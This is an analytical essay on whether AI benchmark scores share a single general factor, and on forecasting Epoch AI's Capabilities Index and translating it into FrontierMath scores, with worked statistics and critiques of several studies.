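More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in Artificial Analysis' results. The paper treats this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because ten tests that mostly measure the same thing provide less information than ten tests of different things. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analysed the data behind the ECI and found one large component and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise.

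| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for the general factor |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those from 2023 or later | about half for the first component |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |

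Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the table was empty. His 90% figure comes from the 19 models with scores on all five of the best-covered benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about the other nine. Epoch AI kept more benchmarks by filling each gap with scores from the five most similar models, which could affect the correlations.

For comparison, the general factor in human intelligence tests accounts for 40–50% of the variance. This doesn't mean that models are more general than people, because human samples don't usually cover a range of ability as wide as toddlers to professors. If they did, the correlations between tests would be much higher.

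### How mixing weak and strong models creates a factor

Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of old and new models. The old ones average 30% on each of two benchmarks and the new ones average 70%. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model's score on one benchmark is unrelated to its score on the other.

The two benchmarks are uncorrelated among old models and among new models. In the combined sample, the difference between the groups adds 20² = 400 to each benchmark's variance and to their covariance, while differences within the groups add 10² = 100 to each variance. The correlation is therefore 400/500, or 0.8. With five such benchmarks, the first component would account for 84% of the variance, although nobody could use one score to choose between two new models.

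Real samples can be even more mixed. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, the models with METR time horizons range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Epoch AI notes that this range helps to explain some high correlations between tests on which current models differ, such as METR's time horizons and FrontierMath.

Krakauer fitted a straight line over time to each benchmark's scores to measure the effect of release date, then analysed only the deviations from that line. Release date accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After he removed its effect, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. So a model that scored better than expected for its date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

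Resources might explain this remaining factor, but release date can't. GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2 70B Chat and scored far higher on Krakauer's combined scale. Companies also release large and small models at about the same time.

Kearns tested the effect of model size by subtracting from each score the part predicted by the model's parameter count. The average correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained. But parameter count leaves out how much text a model trained on, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect training compute.

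Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor an illusory proxy for size. In a plain factor model, the largest factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In a version that included the AI models' sizes and transformed the scores much as a logit does, it explained only 41%. But a version with the transformed scores and no information about size also gave 41%, so the transformation accounts for nearly all of the drop. Including size did improve a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, so size clearly matters, but this comparison doesn't show that the dominant factor is only a proxy for size.

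### One ability or many that improve together

Even if the effects of date and scale were completely removed, a common factor could still arise without any general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this possibility for human intelligence in 1916. If models have 100 small, independent skills and each benchmark uses a random 60 of them, any two benchmarks share 36 skills on average. Their scores then correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6, and the first component of five such benchmarks accounts for 68% of the variance, close to the figure Ilić and Gignac found.

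Overlapping training data and a common list of target benchmarks could have a similar effect. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

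The difference matters for forecasts. If one ability drives all the scores, scores on a test that no developer has heard of should rise along with those on famous tests. If developers pay separately for each gain, scores on the unknown test may not rise at all, and broad progress will last only as long as developers can afford to work on everything. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark of something unusual that models haven't trained on, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. This is hard because outsiders don't know what models saw in training. The choice of benchmark would also be biased, because tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

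### Has the common factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that models have become more specialised since early 2024. He repeated his analysis within separate periods, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

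With GPQA Diamond as a fifth test, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies first scaling up similar models and later choosing different methods, such as long written reasoning and training aimed at code.

This is plausible, but seven or eight models per period are very few, and the four in the last period are too few to test at all. The average score on the five tests also rose from 59% to 80%, so more models were near the ceiling, where small differences are largely noise. This would lower the correlations even if the underlying abilities were still as closely related. In every group that was large enough, his parallel analysis confirmed only the first factor.

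Krakauer also sees trade-offs between abilities. When he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing that component produces this result almost automatically, because it weights all five benchmarks about equally, so what is left of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. That forces the average correlation to about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. In the made-up table of four benchmarks, the same step leaves a correlation of −0.6 between mathematics and coding, although no ability in that example harms another.

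The remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.59, and the one between GSM8K and HumanEval was 0.53. Hard reasoning and routine execution thus seem to vary somewhat separately, at least among these 19 models.

### Developers with different profiles

A general component that explains half the variance still allows large differences between developers. Ho and colleagues looked for these by subtracting the score predicted from each model's overall capability from its actual score. On SWE-bench Verified, models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

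Epoch AI's second component shows a similar division. Its largest positive weights are on tests in which models act as agents, including The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It has negative weights on a video test (−0.35), the visual physics test VPCT (−0.28) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness".

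That component was of borderline significance, but a similar contrast has appeared among newer models. On separate versions of the ECI, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics while Claude Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering. A buyer who used the mathematics score to choose between them for coding would pick the wrong model, and the overall index might not help much either. Epoch AI warns in its FAQ that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

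### Tasks that are easy for people

A single number works even less well when the comparison includes people. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI and VPCT but score close to chance on GPQA's science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, although the newest score near the maximum on the first two ARC-AGI sets. ECI can't represent a person who is better at puzzles and a model that is better at science, because a higher ECI value implies a higher score on every benchmark.

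A Bayesian extension of the ECI, fitted in August 2026, deals with this by giving every test-taker four abilities. Its test-takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The expected score is

*g* + (1 − *g*) · σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*),

where *g* is the score from guessing, the θs are the four abilities, the *a*s describe how much the benchmark depends on each, and *d* is the level that their weighted sum must reach. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The abilities have no fixed meaning in advance, and their names come from the benchmarks that depend on them most.

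| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP, GPQA, FrontierMath | above every group |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | probably above average adults, below experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | about level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | unknown, since no leading model took these tests |

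Models' lead over experts in science partly reflects how much these tests reward broad recall. Experts score 43% on the chemistry part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and the best model scores 81%, but these scores don't measure who does better research.

The four abilities predict left-out scores much better than a single ability does. Using four improved a cross-validation score by about 1,000 points, roughly ten times the gain from the extra assumptions described below.

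However, the data barely support so many unknowns. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six scores for estimating four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of abilities. To get one set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups much lower on agentic capabilities, which would mean models are about to overtake all of them.

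The assumption about new releases is a particular problem for measuring progress, because when a new model has few scores, part of its estimated improvement comes from the assumption. The ordinary ECI doesn't use release dates, so it avoids this circularity.

### Checking an index before relying on it

Anyone with the table of scores can repeat the check for developers' profiles by subtracting the index's prediction from each score and averaging these residuals for each combination of developer and benchmark. Suppose one company's four models beat their predicted coding scores by 6, 9, 4 and 7 points, an average of 6.5. If a single score has noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average has a standard error of 2.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. However, four versions of one model family are not fully independent, and they may all have used the same favourable harness.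 It would be better to look for the same pattern in an outside tester's results before concluding that the models have a special strength in coding.

A harder test is to leave out a benchmark, estimate the models' abilities from the others, and predict the missing scores. Kearns did this for each of the 19 tasks, fitting the relationship on the lowest 80% of scores and testing it on the highest 20%. The table gives the mean squared errors on a transformed scale, where lower is better.

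| Predictor | Average of 19 tasks | One task about listed objects | Liar puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 1.11 | 7.08 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.09 | 5.50 |
| Factors that include size | 1.16 | 0.08 | 4.84 |

Scores on other tasks clearly added information beyond model size. The difference between the last two methods was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of that difference came from a single task. The results for individual tasks are more useful for judging an index. The task about listed objects was easy to predict because another task, with a correlation of 0.93, stayed in the data. The liar puzzle had no such closely correlated task, and its prediction errors were very large. To test whether an index covers unrelated tasks, a researcher should therefore leave out a whole category of tasks at a time and compare the predictions with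 those from release date or model size.

The third check is whether adding or removing models or benchmarks changes the index. Krakauer removed one model at a time and measured the angle by which the first component's weights turned. With four benchmarks, the largest change was 0.2 degrees. With GPQA Diamond added, the largest was 5.6 degrees, from removing DeepSeek V3. When DeepSeek V3 was first added to the data, the weights turned by 6.4 degrees, which Krakauer regards as his most consequential result. But two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical, so they would rank models in nearly the same order.

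Changing the benchmarks had a much larger effect. HumanEval had a weight of 0.45 among five benchmarks and 0.20 among six, though only nine models had scores on all six. In human testing, general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with each other. An index builder can run the same check on AI by splitting the benchmarks into two halves that share no subject, calculating an index from each, and comparing the two indices across models released within a few months of one another.

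### What each use of an aggregate requires

An aggregate is easiest to defend as a summary of existing scores. This use only requires the scores to rise together among the models that readers want to compare, whether the common factor comes from size, effort or ability. The builder should publish the large residuals alongside the total. In Epoch AI's study, the ECI's rank correlation with the benchmarks had a median of 0.90, which is high partly because those benchmarks go into the index. The lowest correlation was 0.46, and a reader who cares about that benchmark should look at its scores directly.

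To be useful as a predictor, the aggregate must predict new models' scores on benchmarks it doesn't include, and do so clearly better than release date and model size do. This doesn't require an explanation of the common factor. But if the relationship depends on developers working on everything at once, it can break when they change priorities, so past accuracy is a weaker guarantee than it would be for a law of nature.

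Calling the aggregate a measure of general ability is a much stronger claim. Kearns recommends two standards from psychology. Tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Epoch AI's median correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them meet the first standard but only weakly meet the second. This is also a problem for separate indices of mathematics or coding, which may mostly measure the same thing as the overall index.

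Correlations between benchmark scores can't show whether a single ability underlies them, because many separate skills can produce the same correlations. A more convincing experiment would be to train a model on one group of tasks and test it on others that were neither in its training data nor among its developer's targets. Large gains on the untrained tasks would support the idea of a general ability, and gains confined to the trained tasks would count against it. Until such results exist, the safer interpretation is that the ECI measures a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes it.

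## Forecasting an index and translating it back into scores

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) was an early attempt to forecast an average over very different tests. OpenAI had published results for eight sizes of GPT-3 on benchmarks in eleven categories, including translation, reading comprehension, arithmetic and unscrambling words. Finnveden put the scores on one scale by subtracting the score expected from guessing, then dividing by the difference between the highest attainable score and the guessing score. Where human scores were available, he set the highest attainable score about 5 points above them. For example, on a four-option test where people score 90%, a model with 60% gets (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 50%.

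Finnveden then averaged over categories rather than single benchmarks. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks and a typical category had four or five, so averaging over benchmarks would have given arithmetic about a fifth of the weight instead of an eleventh. The choice affects the trend because arithmetic scores rose sharply in the largest models. OpenAI's own average over benchmarks accelerated sharply at the end, while his accelerated much less.

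The eight models had all trained on 300 billion tokens, which was more than was efficient for the small ones, so plotting scores against model size would have been misleading. Finnveden plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss and used a scaling law to convert loss into compute. He extended the trends both as straight lines and as S-curves. Reaching near-maximum scores seemed to require at least a thousand times more compute.

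A little over a year later, in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden compared the scores of Google's PaLM with S-curves that he had fitted to GPT-3 alone. PaLM's average was right on trend, but only because misses in both directions cancelled out. PaLM was above the trend on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, and below it on completing passages, resolving pronouns and answering factual questions. GPT-4's average was also on trend across the four benchmarks for which OpenAI reported comparable scores, although it did better than expected on school science questions and worse on two of the other three tests.

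The average also hid tasks that had no steady trend. On arithmetic and unscrambling, scores stayed flat across small models and rose very quickly across larger ones. On ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, only the largest GPT-3 model had begun to improve. Finnveden considered these three tasks too irregular to fit with a straight line but kept them in the average.

He didn't read much into the average's accuracy, because its weights were arbitrary. Google had not published PaLM's loss, so he had to infer it from the model's size and training data. Methods had also improved since GPT-3, which should have put PaLM somewhat above the old curves.

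### A forecast of the ECI for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a similar forecast in Planned Obsolescence, using the ECI. The highest score was then 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest score had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Adding a year's growth gives 169.5, and her median forecast for 31 December was 169.

Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September, slightly above the value of about 164 that Cotra's forecast implied for that month. If no model beats Astra by the end of the year, the index will end 2 points below her median. If it instead keeps rising from 167 at the rate she assumed, it will end the year near 172.

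Epoch AI's own trend line gives almost the same forecast. Epoch AI fitted it to the 13 reasoning models that had set records by 1 September, most recently Claude Fable 5. The line rises by 14 points a year and reaches 169.9 on 31 December, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.3. To calculate the interval, Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and allowed for the usual scatter of models around the line, but did not allow for a change in the trend.

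This interval is for the next record-setting model, whereas Cotra forecast the best value on a given date. That value can stay below the line for months until a new model sets a record. At the end of August, the best value was still Fable 5's 162.5, 2.5 points below the line, and a reader might have suspected a slowdown. Astra came out days later and scored 1.7 points above the line.

### From an index value to a benchmark score

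For each benchmark, Epoch AI publishes a curve that gives the expected score at every ECI value. Cotra estimated that an ECI of 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. She lowered this to perhaps 80% because she expected progress to slow near saturation.

Two points are enough to reconstruct the curve roughly. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, scored 27%, or −0.99 in logits, and an ECI of 169 corresponds to 85%, or 1.73. The slope is about 2.73/19, or 0.144 logits per point, and the benchmark's difficulty is about 157. At an ECI of 154, this curve gives 40%, close to the best actual score at the end of 2025 (40.7%).

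On the same curve, a score of 80% corresponds to an ECI of 166.6, so Cotra's adjustment was equivalent to subtracting 2.4 points from her index forecast, or about two months of progress. Her reason is not very convincing, since the S-curve already slows down near the top. A ceiling below 100% would have been a better reason.

Translating the index adds a second source of error. Models with the same index value get different scores on a benchmark because some suit it better than others. If the index forecast has a standard deviation of σ_C points and single models typically deviate from the benchmark's curve by σ_b logits, the total error in logits is

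√(α²σ_C² + σ_b²),

where α is the benchmark's slope. This assumes that the two errors are independent. Epoch AI's interval for the end of December implies a σ_C of about 3 points, or 0.44 logits on the FrontierMath curve. Suppose σ_b is 0.6 logits. The 80% intervals around a forecast of 85% are then as follows.

| Uncertainty included | 80% interval for the score |
|---|---|
| Index only | 76–91% |
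| Benchmark only | 72–92% |
| Both | 69–94% |

Even a perfect forecast of the index would only narrow the interval from 25 points to 20. The true interval is wider, because the slope and difficulty are also estimates. An index specific to the benchmark's subject can reduce the part of the error that comes from the benchmark. On Epoch AI's mathematics version of the ECI, a value of 170 means that a model does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Astra's mathematics value of 170 corresponds to 87% on the reconstructed curve, compared with 81% for its general value of 167.

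### How the translation did on FrontierMath

Cotra's forecast of 80% is hard to check because FrontierMath was corrected in June. Faulty problems may have capped scores on the old version of Tiers 1–3 at about 57%, so her forecast makes sense only for the corrected version. Astra has since scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which Epoch AI designed to be harder, so it would be surprising if the best model scored below 80% on Tiers 1–3.

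Tier 4 allows a more direct check. Cotra gave no number for it and said her median was whatever score the index implied. Of 48 problems in the original set, GPT-5 Pro (ECI 150.3) solved 6 and GPT-5.2 Pro (ECI 155.1) solved 15. Both models are from late 2025. The table extends a logistic curve through these two scores to later models. The second version of the curve uses both scores divided by 0.6, because 40% of the original problems turned out to be faulty.

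| Model | ECI | Curve ignoring faults | Curve allowing for faults | Score on the corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 66% | 87% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 73% | 91% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 89% | 97% | 97.6% |

The second curve does very well, while the first is up to 17 points too low. But this test uses hindsight, since nobody knew in January that 40% of the problems were faulty. The later models' index values may also partly come from the same Tier 4 scores they appear to predict. The curves also did worse on GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 38% on the original set. The first curve gives 51%, and the second gives 45% after converting back to the original set.

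### Trends, breaks and false alarms

Ho and colleagues introduced the method behind the ECI. They found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year on their scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points, close to Epoch AI's current figure of 14. Extending the trend for three years gave about 4.4 units in October 2028, up from 2.65 for GPT-5.

They converted this into a METR time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval matches their conversion formula only if a week has 168 hours, but METR measures tasks in working time. In 40-hour weeks, the central forecast is about 71 weeks.

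Ho and colleagues tested the method on past data by extending the trend as it stood in September 2024. They deliberately chose the worst moment for the forecast, just as reasoning models arrived. The forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when every new record came from a reasoning model.

The size of such a miss depends on how far back the data go. In Epoch AI's current table, which starts in 2023, the record score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3 points a year. Extending that line to August 2025 gives about 133, but GPT-5 reached 150 that month. The line is very uncertain, since the 90% interval for GPT-4's score alone allows slopes from 0 to 7 points a year, but even the steepest slope would have given a forecast far below 150.

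Ho and colleagues then looked for a change of pace in the full record. Their program fits a line with one bend at the best-fitting date and reports an acceleration if the slope increases by more than a factor of 2. It placed the bend in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 before and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold.

Ho and colleagues also ran the method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated. It falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. A detection is therefore weak evidence of a real acceleration. Even if the method detected every real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or 2.6, raising a 20% chance to at most 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

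Later analyses found a change of roughly the same size. With data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Ho and colleagues' slopes convert to 8.4 and 16.4. In September 2026, using data only from 2023 onwards, Epoch AI reported 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. These analyses use mostly the same scores, so they are not independent confirmations.

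The September analysis also describes a somewhat different event, with a jump in scores as well as a change in pace. Its two lines overlap in time. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above the other line, which is about nine months of progress at the slower pace. A method that allows only a change in slope has to count some of that jump as faster growth.

The best evidence for an acceleration comes from Epoch AI's report of April 2026, because Epoch AI tested forecasts on later data. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and measured their errors over the next six months. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best on the ECI and two other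 measures, but several curves that keep accelerating also did well. The report is therefore much stronger evidence for a past acceleration than for any particular rate of future growth.

### A straight line on one scale can bend on another

The assumed curve between capability and score also affects whether progress looks steady. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 80% in one year and to 95% in the next. The table converts these scores into capability using four different curves. The units differ between rows, so the two years can be compared only within a row.

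| Assumed curve | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Apparent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | 0.30 | 0.15 | halves |
| Normal (from the bell curve) | 0.84 | 0.80 | about steady |
| Logistic | 1.39 | 1.56 | rises slightly |
| Cauchy (much longer tails) | 1.38 | 4.94 | more than triples |

The scores from this one benchmark can't show which curve is right. The problem is smaller with many overlapping benchmarks, because a new model usually scores in the middle range on some of them, where all the curves are nearly straight. But the data still don't show that the logistic curve is the right one. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with cut-offs (*R*² = 0.868) fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve (*R*² = 0.864).

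According to the essay, using another S-curve would leave the broad picture much the same. A more serious problem is that the ECI assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without this assumption, the scores may still show how the models rank, but not how far apart they are. And even a perfect scale would only measure success at answering benchmark questions. A model could make two equal gains on that scale, and the first could increase its usefulness much more than the second.

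People's impressions of progress can differ from the index. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many users found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller, or that the sparse early data are unreliable. The essay's explanation is that the gaps depend on modelling assumptions and need not match anyone's impressions.

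One reply is that people can still judge a scale by what it predicts. The essay's author agrees, citing football statistics, which can help predict who wins without capturing everything that makes a good footballer. This reply is good enough for forecasting scores, because stretching the ECI scale changes no expected score as long as the benchmarks' curves stretch with it. Stretching only changes which trends are straight lines, and a forecaster can compare scales by fitting a straight line to early models on each and checking which line better predicts later scores.

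Even with the reply, the claim that AI capability has grown twice as fast since 2024 is still unsupported. Another scale could rank the models in the same order but give a different ratio, and no benchmark score could establish which ratio was right.

### Changing benchmarks and changing past values

The benchmarks in the index also change, and the essay suggests that this may explain the acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared from that year on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. The new benchmarks' slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The author thinks the index may have shifted towards reasoning models' strengths just as those models arrived.

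METR's time horizons began growing faster around the same time, but the essay argues that they may have the same problem. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single steps in software work, and most of the rest are longer tasks that separate models more sharply. Progress seems to accelerate roughly where models move from the first group to the second. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration.

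The author calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may separate models better, in which case the index would handle them correctly. A real acceleration limited to mathematics and code would also fit the evidence. Epoch AI points out that models are easier to train in these subjects because computers can check the answers.

Past values of the index also change whenever Epoch AI refits it. The table compares Epoch AI's September 2026 values with those from an edition that used data up to December 2025.

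| Model | Earlier edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 |
| o3-pro | 148.75 | 147.51 | −1.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.45 | 142.99 | +2.54 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.12 | 122.56 | +3.44 |

Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier edition and is slightly behind it in the newer one. The newer edition also includes GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, at 155.07. This raises the best value at the end of 2025 from 154 to 155, and Cotra's calculation would give 170.6 instead of 169.5. The difference hardly matters for a trend over several years, but it could change the answer to a question about whether the index will reach 169 or 170, so the question should specify the edition.

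### Checking an index forecast

An index forecast needs to be tested on later data, because a close fit to past values doesn't show that the index can be forecast. Astra provides such a test, since Epoch AI fitted its line without Astra's score. Astra scored 167, well inside the 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8 for early September. But that interval spans more than seven months of progress, so one success is weak evidence. The failed forecast from September 2024 shows that such intervals don't account for changes in how developers train models.

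An index used to predict a benchmark score should also be more accurate than extrapolating that benchmark directly. In 2025, the best FrontierMath score rose by 0.8 logits if the starting point is OpenAI's figure for o3, or by 1.1 if it is Epoch AI's. The same gain in 2026 would give 60–67% on Tiers 1–3, far below the 85% that Cotra derived from the index.

On Tier 4, the line through the benchmark's own records up to May gave about 72% for September. Cotra's January trend for the index, combined with the curve that ignores faults, gives 81%. Astra scored 97.6%, so both forecasts were too low, but the one based on the index was closer. The corrected problems account for an unknown part of both errors. In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, the most accurate forecasts also used a measure of general ability as an intermediate step.

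Ho and colleagues expect the index to help most with benchmarks that have few scores of their own. They think extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may be better where models differ a lot in their strengths. Direct extrapolation is probably better for WeirdML, for example, because its progress stayed steady when the ECI accelerated.

Finally, a forecast of 169 should mean much the same after the benchmarks change. To check this, Epoch AI could fit the index once with only the benchmarks available when the forecast was made and once with the current set, then compare the growth of the same models. It could also leave out FrontierMath when using the index to predict FrontierMath. The essay's author suggests fitting the index separately to older and newer benchmarks, but did not run this related test. If the acceleration appeared only with the newer benchmarks, a forecaster would have little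 reason to expect the same pace on a test of something else.
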